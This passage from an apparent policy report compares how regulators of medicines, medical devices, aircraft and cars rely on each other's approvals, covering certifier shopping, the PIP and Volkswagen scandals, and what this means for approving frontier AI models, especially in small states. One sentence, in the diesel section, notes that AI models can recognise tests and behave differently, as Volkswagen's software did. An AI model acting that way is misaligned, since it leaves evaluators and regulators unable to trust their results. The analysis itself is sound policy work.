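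GAO counted about 100 FDA inspections replaced by European reports in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 in 2023. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* gives 368 recognised routine inspections for the EU in fiscal year 2025, but the two agencies count differently, so the 2023 and 2025 figures are not directly comparable.

Both sides kept the right to inspect factories in the other's territory. The FDA still does so when a European report does not cover what the agency needs, when a confidential informant has raised a concern, or when it expects a lawsuit. Sometimes no suitable report exists because the laws differ. American law, for example, treats sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as drugs, while European regulators treat them as cosmetics.

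GAO also shows why the years of preparation were worthwhile. Without a recognition agreement, the FDA can still use another regulator's reports, but its staff must assess each one separately. One such report was three pages long and had too little detail to be useful.

### Effects on trade and use by companies

Agreements that countries put into practice seem to increase trade, but the evidence is thin. Correia de Brito and colleagues summarise a 2009 survey of the research. Of nine studies based on interviews, questionnaires or cases, six found a clear positive effect, and three found little or none. Two of three statistical studies also found a positive effect. The third looked at the agreement between Australia and the EU only two or three years after it started, which may have been too early to find an effect.

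A 2007 statistical study by Baller separated companies starting to export from those that already did. Recognition agreements made companies more likely to start exporting. Among existing exporters, the agreements had little or no effect on trade in telecoms equipment but a strong effect on trade in medical devices. The telecoms result makes sense because an established exporter has usually already found a foreign laboratory it trusts, as the American boatbuilders had.

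The *Survey on Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs)* (2023), by the Commission's trade department (DG Trade), cites estimates from earlier research of larger benefits, with exports rising by 15 to 40 per cent. The survey received usable answers from 59 certification bodies and laboratories, about 6 per cent of those in the EU. Of these respondents, 59 per cent wanted to use existing agreements or see them expanded, and they most wanted to expand the agreement with the United States. Bodies with an interest in the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the result is weak evidence of what the other 94 per cent want.

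Removing duplicate tests also leaves most of the cost of different rules in place. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite 2009 estimates that put the cost of regulatory barriers between the United States and the EU at 19 to 23 per cent for telecoms equipment, even though the telecoms annex worked. The figure was 6.5 per cent for electrical and electronic goods, where the safety annex had failed. The sectors differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that companies spend much more on designing products for two sets of rules than on having them tested twice. But if an AI developer offers the same model everywhere, it has no second design to pay for, so repeated reviews could make up a larger share of the cost.

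### How Switzerland lost recognition for medical devices

The EU and Switzerland have had a mutual recognition agreement since 2002. Switzerland copied the EU's medical device rules closely, regulators on both sides cooperated, and Swiss manufacturers could sell in the EU much as if they were based there.

On 26 May 2021 the EU's stricter device regulation began to apply. The EU and Switzerland needed to update the device chapter to refer to it, and Switzerland had already adapted its own law. But the EU had made updates depend on progress towards a broader agreement on Switzerland's part in the single market. The Swiss government broke off those talks the same day, and the chapter was no longer updated, although neither side claimed that Swiss devices had become less safe.

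Swiss makers now had to appoint a representative in the EU and change their labels, as American or Chinese makers did. The Commission also stopped accepting device certificates from Swiss bodies. The industry association Swiss Medtech estimated the cost at 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year after that, or about 2 and 1.4 per cent of the industry's exports to the EU. These are a lobby group's forecasts, and they exclude the effect on the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, which lost full access to the EU's system for sharing information about faulty devices.

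Switzerland kept accepting European certificates without getting the same treatment in return, because its hospitals depended on imported devices. But it required foreign makers to appoint a Swiss representative, which gave some suppliers a reason to leave a small market. In November 2022 the Swiss parliament instructed the government to also accept devices cleared under non-European systems, particularly by the FDA. The government had not completed the necessary change in the law by mid-2025. A package of agreements that Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating in December 2024 would update the device chapter, but Switzerland must first ratify it.

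### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program does part of what the 1998 device annex was supposed to do. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use the same audit of a manufacturer but make their own decisions about its devices. They piloted the programme from 2014 to 2016 and put it into full operation in 2017.

The manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have recognised. Its auditors check the company's design, production, purchasing and complaint procedures against the international standard ISO 13485 and the extra requirements of each participating country where the company sells. They grade each failure on a common five-point scale and quickly alert the regulators to the most serious ones. Smaller audits follow in each of the next two years, and then the cycle starts again. The regulators jointly supervise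 the auditing organisations and watch some audits in person.

Each regulator decides how much weight to give the audit report. Canada has required the audit since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts it in place of a routine inspection but still investigates suspected problems itself. Passing the audit does not get any product approved, so one country can accept the audit and still refuse a heart valve that another has approved.

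In 1998 each side had to learn the other's system and trust bodies the other had chosen, whereas the five regulators agreed on one method and supervise the auditors jointly. Manufacturers still pay their auditors and can choose among several, which creates some of the temptations that have troubled Europe's notified bodies.

### Aircraft validation and the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on each other much more when deciding whether to approve a product. An aircraft maker first seeks a type certificate from the authority in its own country, which for Boeing is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To sell the aircraft to European airlines, Boeing also needs a certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under a 2008 agreement between the United States and the EU, EASA validates the American certificate instead of repeating all the work. It examines areas where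 European requirements differ and parts of the design that are new or especially important to safety. It relies on the FAA for most of the rest, then issues its own certificate. For some minor changes, each authority accepts the other's approval without review.

The FAA certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it later that month. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could automatically push the nose down based on data from only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

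The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. The panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had assessed it properly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. EASA did not examine the software closely either, because Boeing had not presented it as critical. EASA was relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing, so the European certificate added little protection against this fault.

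After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and EASA followed a day later. The FAA, the authority everyone else had relied on, waited until 13 March. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and carry out a broader review of the flight controls, including its own test flights. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. EASA waited another ten weeks and added conditions, including a procedure for pilots to silence a false stall warning and a temporary ban on autopilot use in certain high-precision landings.

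European checks of later American aircraft also became stricter. In January 2021 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told members of the European Parliament that the agency would get more involved in American projects and do more of its own safety assessments. The same month Boeing announced changes to the flight-control electronics of its next large jet, the 777X, after discussions with regulators. EASA continued to validate American approvals, but it relied less on the FAA's assessments.

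EASA could do this because it had its own engineers and test pilots, and because Boeing needed the European market. Most countries have neither advantage.

### Conditions for a working agreement

Similar rules seem to help mutual recognition a great deal without being essential. The marine agreement and the failed device annex are consistent with similar rules being necessary, but the EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand worked well in five sectors without the rules converging, although they covered little trade. Governments that check AI models currently do so very differently, as the American and Chinese tests show. But AI rules are new, and Correia de Brito and colleagues argue that regulators find it easier to agree before their positions have hardened.

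Mutual recognition agreements with a narrow scope have better support. Regulators have been much more willing to accept another country's laboratory measurement, factory inspection or company audit than its judgement that a product is safe. A broad agreement that ran smoothly for years between countries with different rules would be strong evidence against this claim. For AI, governments could start by accepting an audit of how a developer protects its parameters from theft, or the results of one specified test on one identified version. The single audit programme would be a good template, because many countries could use one audit of a developer's safety procedures and still decide about each model themselves. This would save less work than a single approval, but it doesn't require countries to agree on how much risk to accept.

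Joint inspections are probably necessary where regulators have to trust each other's judgement, but they are not enough. The failed drug annex of 1998, *U.S. - EC MRA Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices Annex*, also provided for joint training and joint inspections. AI testers have begun working together through the international measurement network, which has held three joint exercises. Its members have not agreed to accept each other's results, and China is not a member.

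The two drug annexes suggest that the regulator itself must also want the agreement and have the legal power to carry it out. If this is right, an AI agreement negotiated mainly by trade ministries will stall when it reaches the testers. The testers have something to gain, because skilled staff are scarce everywhere and a foreign report could free them to test other models. But the legal power is mostly missing. The EU can recognise foreign bodies only for AI systems that need a conformity assessment, and American testers have no power to approve models, so they could not grant approval based on a foreign report.

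Mutual recognition also requires a stable political relationship. Switzerland met nearly every technical condition and still lost recognition. An agreement can limit the damage by stating what happens to existing certificates when it ends. Under the 1998 text, each side must keep accepting earlier results unless a regulator objects on safety or similar grounds. Political stability looks like a weak point for AI. In June 2026 the American government cut off foreign users' access to two models without notice, and an agreement about test results would not have prevented it.

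A country that relies on a foreign authority's approval should keep the right to recheck the product. The FDA and its European counterparts kept this right for drug factories, and EASA needed it after the 737 MAX crashes. For an AI model that runs on computers abroad, the right would have to include access to the test file and to the exact version tested. No published American rule gives a foreign authority access to either.

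## Regulatory arbitrage: choosing the easiest authority or avoiding approval

A country that keeps the right to recheck foreign approvals can still lose control if developers choose who approves their models or avoid approval. A developer that finds the country's requirements too strict can get approval from a more lenient body whose decisions the country accepts, release the model only where no approval is needed, or serve the country's users from abroad without approval.

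The best evidence on lenient approval comes from medical devices and cars, because in the EU, approval from one notified body or one national authority is enough to sell a product across the whole market. The evidence on AI so far concerns delayed releases and users who get around a block.

### How repeated applications defeat a good check

Suppose each certifier wrongly passes an unsafe product 5 per cent of the time, and certifiers decide independently. If an applicant can try k certifiers one after another, the chance that all of them refuse is (0.95)^k, so the chance that at least one passes the product is 1 − (0.95)^k. That is 40 per cent with ten certifiers and 92 per cent with fifty, even if no certifier is corrupt or unusually careless.

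A shared register of refusals can change this a great deal, depending on what certifiers must do with the information. The table gives the chance that an unsafe product eventually gets a certificate.

| After the first refusal | Ten certifiers | Fifty certifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Other certifiers don't know about it | 40% | 92% |
| Other certifiers know, look harder and wrongly pass only 1% | 13% | 42% |
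| The applicant gets one second opinion, at the usual standard | 10% | 10% |
| The refusal is final | 5% | 5% |

If certifiers wrongly refuse 20 per cent of safe products, making every refusal final would keep them off the market. Allowing one second opinion would cut the share kept out to 4 per cent, but would roughly double an unsafe product's chance of approval.

The independence assumption can fail in two ways. If all certifiers use the same test and miss the same flaws, an unsafe product that passes one will pass them all, and the chance of success stays at 5 per cent however many certifiers the applicant tries. Certifiers may also differ in strictness. Suppose nine out of ten wrongly pass 1 per cent of unsafe products and the tenth passes 41 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but an applicant who knows which certifier is lenient can go there first and succeed 41 per cent of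 the time. A register cannot prevent that first success, because there is no earlier refusal to record, so only better supervision of the weakest certifier would help.

EU medical device law already has most of what a register needs. Article 53 of the 2017 regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, forbids manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to declare earlier refusals and withdrawals. If a manufacturer withdraws before a decision, the notified body must tell the others, so a manufacturer that expects a refusal cannot start again elsewhere without the other bodies knowing. The Swiss rule, which Lawbrary reproduces, also covers refusals in states that have an agreement with Switzerland.

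A register should also record the reason for each refusal. According to Emergo by UL's *MDR and IVDR Notified Body Survey Data Through June 2023*, 75 per cent of refusals under the new device rules were for incomplete applications or products outside the notified body's remit. Those refusals give little indication of whether a device is safe.

### The invented hip implant

In 2012 the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested how easily a bad product could find a certifier. Experts wrote a file for a nonexistent hip replacement, based on a banned product that had reportedly caused problems in thousands of patients. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes how certifiers, known as notified bodies, gave it provisional approval, first in Slovakia and then in the Czech Republic. A representative of one notified body said they were on the side of the manufacturer,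 not the patients. According to the note, the fee depended on whether the product passed.

A full certificate from either country would have opened the whole EU market. The approvals were only provisional, so a later check might still have stopped the implant. The journalists were looking for weak certifiers, so their test does not show how common such certifiers were. But a manufacturer with a bad product would look for them too, and would need only one. The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests* makes the same point, that the system was only as strong as its weakest link.

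### PIP and the liability of its certifier

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with unapproved silicone gel. Its certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. There is no clear evidence that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for leniency, but the case shows that a certifier can miss a lot when it relies on what the manufacturer presents, and that victims may wait a long time for compensation.

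The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, describes how TÜV Rheinland's auditors missed PIP's use of unapproved gel in its implants. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and certified the design of the implants in March 2004, when PIP had already been using the unapproved gel for well over a year. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together. It deleted the records of its unapproved gel purchases from its database but did not falsify the figures for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and did not notice the discrepancy between purchases of approved gel and production.

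The court held that TÜV had breached its duty of vigilance. The mismatch between gel and implants was obvious and justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV could then have confirmed the fraud by asking the supplier how much gel it had delivered. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP le TGI de Paris écarte la responsabilité du certificateur TÜV* gives an estimate of 300,000 women with PIP implants worldwide and reports more than 7,500 ruptures.

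TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that it was itself a victim of a sophisticated fraud, as the criminal courts had found, and that its job was to check the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. The EU's Court of Justice partly supported this view of the job in 2017, when it ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps if there are signs that a device may break the rules. The court left it to each country's courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from the certifier (Palmer and Campbell, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017).

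Before that ruling, a commercial court in Toulon had held TÜV liable, while every German court that had considered the issue had not, according to The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In 2021 a French appeal court accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others because their papers did not prove that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021)). The 2023 ruling upheld the finding of negligence but overturned the award of damages in the case before it. The appeal court had held TÜV liable for implants sold since April 2001, before the fraud began. A new appeal court then had to decide on damages, more than thirteen years after inspectors discovered the fraud. Such slow and uncertain liability probably does little to deter careless certifiers.

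The United States refused to allow PIP's silicone implants in 2000. BMJ (2012) lists them among devices that the FDA rejected and the EU approved, along with the ASR, a metal hip implant that was later recalled. TÜV argued in court that nobody had told it about the American refusal. With an international register, TÜV would have known. The refusal came two years before PIP started using the unapproved gel, so it could not have revealed the fraud, but it might have given TÜV a reason to look harder. Even today, Article 53 requires manufacturers to declare only refusals by other notified bodies, which do not include the FDA.

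### Diesel cars that passed the test

European carmakers choose among national approval authorities and usually pay the laboratories that test their cars. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during that test. About 11 million cars, 8.5 million of them in Europe, had the software and had passed every test the authorities required.

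In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. American regulators had also certified the cars, but they refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results, and it confessed. This supports Carpenter and Ezell's argument that a company that needs future approvals has a reason to cooperate. The European Commission's research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but no national authority in Europe uncovered the software.

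Some authorities were reluctant to act even afterwards. In December 2016 the Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom for not penalising the Volkswagen group, whose cars they had approved. Germany accused Fiat Chrysler of letting some models reduce their emissions controls after about 22 minutes, just longer than the official test. Fiat Chrysler denied using illegal software. Italy, which had approved the cars, defended them, and Germany could not withdraw the Italian approvals.

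It is hard to show that carmakers chose these authorities because they were lenient. The authorities may instead have been loyal to their domestic industry. That possibility matters for AI because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Countries that accepted approval from a developer's home state might be relying on the authority with the strongest reason to approve its models. AI models can also recognise tests, as Volkswagen's software did, but they may do so without any engineer having intended it.

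### What stricter oversight achieved

After the implant scandals, the EU made it harder to become a notified body and had experts from the Commission and other countries help assess the applicants. The number of notified bodies for devices fell from 75 to 58 according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, and from 81 to 56 according to the Irish Times.

Having fewer certifiers makes little difference by itself. If each certifier has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe product, a product that can try all of them gets through 98 per cent of the time with 81 certifiers and 94 per cent of the time with 56. If stricter supervision also cut the error rate of the remaining 56 to 1 per cent, the figure would fall to 43 per cent, which would still be too high without a register.

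The 2017 regulation required all notified bodies to apply for designation again. By August 2019 the Commission had received 52 applications and carried out 33 joint assessments, but its database listed only three designated bodies (Brennan, 2019, *EC Designates Third Notified Body Under MDR*). Several other bodies had decided not to apply. There were 11 designated bodies by February 2020, three months before the regulation was due to apply. The EU then delayed that date by a year because of the pandemic.

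The shortage left a long queue. By June 2023 manufacturers had submitted 13,177 applications and received 3,899 certificates, according to Emergo by UL. In the previous three months they had submitted about 1,760 applications and received about 950 certificates, so the queue was still growing. Most notified bodies said a certificate took more than 13 months. RAPS's *Experts Notified body survey shows MDR IVDR progress* reports that applications had reached 26,185 a year later. To avoid shortages of devices, the EU let many older ones stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 without a new certificate.

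It is less clear whether patients are safer. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) summarises an evaluation which found that the rules were making devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost. The evaluation also found that gaps in the clinical evidence made it harder to show that the rules had met their safety aims, and that some innovative and niche devices had become harder to get. By the time of the proposal there were 51 notified bodies, and they still applied the rules differently, so manufacturers can still gain by choosing which one to use.

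The Commission now wants to relax some of the rules, which it estimates would save more than 3 billion euros a year. Certificates would no longer expire after at most five years, and notified bodies would review them periodically instead. BEUC, which represents consumer groups, objects in *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026) that this could let problems go unnoticed. It also wants auditors to be able to make surprise visits even when they have no specific suspicion. TÜV-Verband, the German testing companies' association, warns in *Pressegespräch zur Sicherheit von Medizinprodukten* (2026) that the changes would greatly reduce patient safety. Its members are paid to do these audits, but the PIP case supports the argument for surprise visits.

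For cars, the EU responded with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. Each member state must now test at least one car already on sale for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls throughout the EU and fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros for each car that breaks the rules, so it can act even if the national authority that approved a car is lenient. Newer diesels emit much less on the road than those of 2015, but it is hard to tell how much the new powers contributed. Since 2017 the EU has also required emissions tests on public roads before approval, which probably explains much of the improvement.

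### Certifiers for AI

Developers cannot yet choose among certifiers for frontier models, because no country has any. Some providers of high-risk AI systems will be able to choose among notified bodies once the EU's assessments begin. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, warn that auditors hired by a developer may cater to its interests. The private regulators proposed by Hadfield and Clark would face the same temptation.

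A register would be easier to run for frontier models than for medical devices in one respect, since a few companies build the models and a refusal would be hard to hide. But it would also be harder because the register would have to link related versions of a model. Otherwise, a developer could train a refused model a little further and submit the result as a new one.

Rechecks are the part of the car regulation most worth copying. An authority could test models already on the market through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot link to the authority. This would be like measuring a car's emissions on the road, and it would work for any model available over the internet.

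### Models held back from Europe

Developers have already released some AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. In May 2023 Google made its chatbot Bard available in about 180 countries and territories, but not in the EU. Ireland's data protection authority said the following month that Google had not given it enough information about privacy, and Bard reached the EU in July. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, but did not offer it in the EU or the United Kingdom until the end of February 2025.

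In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. When it published the weights of Llama 3.2 that September, the licence did not give people living in the EU or companies based there the right to use the multimodal versions. They could still use products that others had built with those models.

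None of these products was waiting for the kind of approval a car needs. Google's delay concerned data protection, and Meta's complaint was largely about whether it could train on Europeans' data. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, and Sora was also late in the United Kingdom, which had no such law. These cases show that developers will hold a product back from a market of about 450 million people when they dislike or are unsure of its rules, but not how long they would wait for an approval.

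An approval requirement is meant to keep dangerous models out, so a developer's decision to hold a model back is not always a failure of regulation. A developer that avoids the EU can still release its models in many other markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions required model developers to evaluate their models.

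### Users who reach the model anyway

A national authority can block a model that runs on servers abroad, but determined users can often get around the block. After Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI cut off Italian users. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that bypass internet blocks. The recovery may have had other causes too, but the block does not seem to have held back skilled users for long.

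Downloadable weights are harder still to control. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy, and American companies such as Microsoft were already offering it from their own servers. This hardly mattered to Italy, because the authority was worried about personal data going to China, and copies running elsewhere did not send any there. But a danger in the model itself, such as an ability to help make weapons, would have been present in every copy.

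Meta's licence has a similar weakness. It can discourage a European company, which has lawyers and could be sued, but it cannot stop someone in Europe from downloading a copy that someone else has posted.

A national approval requirement therefore works best on organisations that the state already supervises. The state can require hospitals, banks and public offices to use only approved models, and can punish domestic companies that sell access to unapproved ones. The requirement does little to stop criminals, who will use an unapproved model if it is more useful to them.

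The developer's home state can stop a model that stays on the developer's servers, as the American export controls of June 2026 showed, but it cannot stop one whose weights are already public. To keep a dangerous model's weights from spreading, every country with a developer able to build such a model would have to control publication. Otherwise, the most permissive of those countries would decide for the rest whether the weights are released, much as the most lenient certifier can decide for the whole EU.

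### Whether strict rules spread

Companies sometimes apply one market's strict rules everywhere because that is cheaper than running two systems. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the EU. If it works for AI, strict approval rules might lead developers to make their models safer for everyone. The mapping study summarises two opposing views on this.

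Christoph (2026) argues that the EU cannot count on AI developers to apply its rules in other countries. To comply with the EU's data protection law, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, however, can offer the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. It can give European customers full risk assessments and other customers the legal minimum at little extra cost, because the expensive part was building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the rules require changes to the model itself and the EU specifies those changes early enough to influence development.

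Iradukunda (2025) argues that the EU's code of practice already sets a worldwide minimum for the developers that sign it. Its safety measures apply to the model and not to the products built on it, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

The two arguments are mostly about different duties, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a separate European version of a model would cost a developer 50 million dollars to train and maintain, while applying the European safety training everywhere would cost it 20 million in lost sales elsewhere. The developer would keep one version, and users in Brazil would get the European protection. If a separate set of documents for Europe cost only 100,000 dollars, the developer would write one and leave Brazilian customers with less information.

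Many safeguards fall between these two cases. Filters that block dangerous requests usually run alongside the model, and a developer can change their settings by country without retraining anything. So a European rule that requires such filters might improve safety only in Europe, even though it applies to the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data is much more likely to benefit everyone, because it changes the parameters that all users share. A regulator that wants its rules to spread should favour such measures where they work.

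The Brussels effect also depends on developers staying in the European market and on the EU enforcing its rules. Meta held back its multimodal models from the EU, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the code. The mapping study cites Anton Leicht, who argues that the EU's technology rules spread abroad when they attracted little political attention, which is no longer the case for AI. The EU is still too large a market for most developers to abandon, so its rules probably influence some models. But this influence comes from the size of its market, so a small country that copied the rules would not gain it.

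## How small states can approve models with little capacity of their own

Most countries have no law that would let them approve a frontier model and no officials who could examine one. Small states have long had the same problem with medicines. Many of them use another regulator's assessment, a practice called regulatory reliance, so they need to check only the few things that differ at home. They could do much the same with AI models, but no authority yet gives other countries a full assessment of a frontier model to rely on.

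### What capacity exists

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper released in August 2026 by researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, a think tank, covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, from the EU and Japan to Kenya and Peru. The researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 provisions (22 per cent) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil had more than half of those 85, and ten jurisdictions had none.

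Evaluation matters most for approval, but only six of the 136 provisions on it were binding. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, though the detailed findings include Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a requirement. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

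The study relied on documents, which may not show how rules work in practice. One Japanese expert, for example, said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a rule that is not legally binding can still have force. The study left out national security, where governments may have unpublished testing arrangements, and used AI translation for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. It also covered only jurisdictions with some economic or diplomatic weight. Even the least populous, Singapore, has about six million people, so the results probably overstate what a country like Barbados has in place.

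In November, Qiao and colleagues published an assessment of how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. They counted the countries with "relatively stable arrangements" for each of 22 capacities, four of which are directly relevant to approval.

| Capacity | Share of countries | What a country needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and system-level evaluation | Under 40% | Published tests of whole systems by domestic institutions, plus red-team results or official rules and methods |
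| Independent verification | Over 40% | A formal assessment or certification scheme, plus continuing supervision or published findings |
| Incident reporting | About 25% | An official channel, a legal duty to report and records of incidents handled |
| Deployment controls | About 20% | Rules for deployment or risk reduction, and at least one actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction since 2024 |

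These criteria are fairly generous to governments. A voluntary certification scheme can count as independent verification, and a company's tests of its own models can count as national red-teaming. The shares are therefore weak evidence of whether an authority could examine a foreign model. The sample also includes the United States and China, and only three of the 24 countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are in the World Bank's two lowest income groups. The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the World Internet Conference itself. It warned that an arrangement may exist even if the group found no evidence of it.

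Experience with medicines suggests that these gaps will close slowly. *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* (Preston, Dias and colleagues, 2020) cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that 99 of 194 countries had only some elements of a system for regulating medicines, and that 50 had a stable one. The paper, written by staff of the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's office for the Americas, also reports that capacity in the region was lower in countries with smaller populations and smaller economies, but was not linked to income per person. A rich country of 300,000 people can pay a toxicologist well and still have trouble finding one. It would probably have even more trouble finding someone who can test a frontier model.

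### How regulators of medicines and devices rely on others

WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends reliance to all regulators, not only poorly funded ones. It advises them to use other authorities' work where they can and to concentrate on work that only they can do, such as monitoring side effects and checking products on sale. To help regulators choose whom to rely on, WHO also evaluates authorities and publishes a list of those that meet its standards. Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland were the first three listed, in October 2023, so a country with a small population can become a reference for others.

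Preston and colleagues apply this advice to states with about 1.5 million people or fewer. Such a state should authorise medicines, monitor them on the market and license importers. It doesn't need a national testing laboratory, which is expensive, if it can use one elsewhere. Before relying on a foreign approval, it must confirm that the medicine is the same one the foreign authority approved, made in the same factory and on the same production line.

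The Caribbean Regulatory System helps 15 states and territories, with a combined population of 17 million, approve medicines. Before it existed, some of them had no medicines regulator, and at least one had a backlog of more than two hundred drugs, according to RAPS's *Caribbean Regulatory System Begins Recommending*. Preston and colleagues report that approvals in most Caribbean countries took years.

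Liberti, Extavour and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines*, describe how the Caribbean system reviews medicines for its member states. A manufacturer may apply only if WHO or a listed reference authority, such as the FDA or Brazil's regulator, has already approved the medicine. The manufacturer declares that the product is the same as the approved one, and the Caribbean staff check its formula, packaging and factories against the original approval. They also look for evidence that the medicine stays stable in a hot, very humid climate, which a regulator in a colder country might not have needed. If they are satisfied, they recommend the medicine to the member states, which have 60 days to accept or reject it.

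In its early years, the system did this with one full-time technical officer and one or two part-time ones. The median time from application to recommendation was 57.5 days for ten products in 2017 and 148 days for eleven in 2018. The full-time post was vacant from December 2017 to March 2018, and more products in 2018 needed a new kind of check. Waiting and assessment times returned to their 2017 levels in the second half of 2018. The samples are tiny and the system's own staff helped write the paper, but the figures show that one person can do a lot with other people's assessments and that the system depends heavily on that person.

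After a recommendation, a state still has to approve the product itself. If it used all of its 60 days, the 2017 process would have taken almost four months, about as long as the 120 days that Guyana allows for its own national route. The Caribbean route therefore helps Guyana mainly when its officials are too busy to meet that target. They had used it to register 164 products by June 2025, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). Other states have been slower to join. In 2023, *Comparison of the Latin America Regulation Landscape and International Reference Health Authorities* listed only Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago as having adopted the system. The system's funding was also uncertain. It charged fees, but a staff member told DIA Global Forum's *Special Section* that the Gates Foundation and PAHO still funded it.

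Larger and richer regulators rely on others too. Singapore has a shortened review for medical devices and also faster routes, for which it considers how many recognised authorities have approved a device and the device's safety record. According to IMDRF, Australia chose the foreign authorities whose device approvals it recognises by considering factors such as how similar their rules are, how well they monitor products after sale, their expertise and their willingness to cooperate.

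Australia and the United Kingdom accept some of each other's device certificates under a mutual recognition agreement, which IMDRF described as operating in February 2026. Britain accepts certain certificates that the Australian regulator has issued to Australian manufacturers and does not review them again. In late 2024 the British regulator also consulted on a broader route for devices that other trusted regulators had approved. It opened such a route for medicines in January 2024 and promises a decision within 60 days in the simplest cases and 110 in others.

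### A reliance procedure for an AI model

Suppose country Z, with a million people, employs three officials to approve AI models. If each works 220 days a year, together they have 660 working days. At the 150 assessor-days assumed earlier for a full review, they could examine four models a year and do nothing else. If they instead spent 10 days on each model reading another authority's report and 15 on local tests, they could examine 26. The officials could proceed in six steps.

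1. Choose reference authorities in advance. Z publishes a list and its reasons, using criteria like Australia's. IMDRF's definition of a reference authority includes trusted institutions as well as governments, so Z could include a testing institute that has no power to approve anything. It could also rely on different bodies for different questions, such as one for hacking ability and another for children's safety. At least one should be outside the developer's home country, because a government may be reluctant to block its own company's product.

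2. Confirm that the version is the same. For a downloadable model, Z's officials can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one in the report. They cannot do this for a model on the developer's servers. There, the developer would have to declare in writing that Z's users will get the tested parameters, filters, tools and settings. The officials could then put some of the report's test questions to the model through an ordinary customer account. Similar answers would not prove that the version was the same, but very different ones would be a reason to stop.

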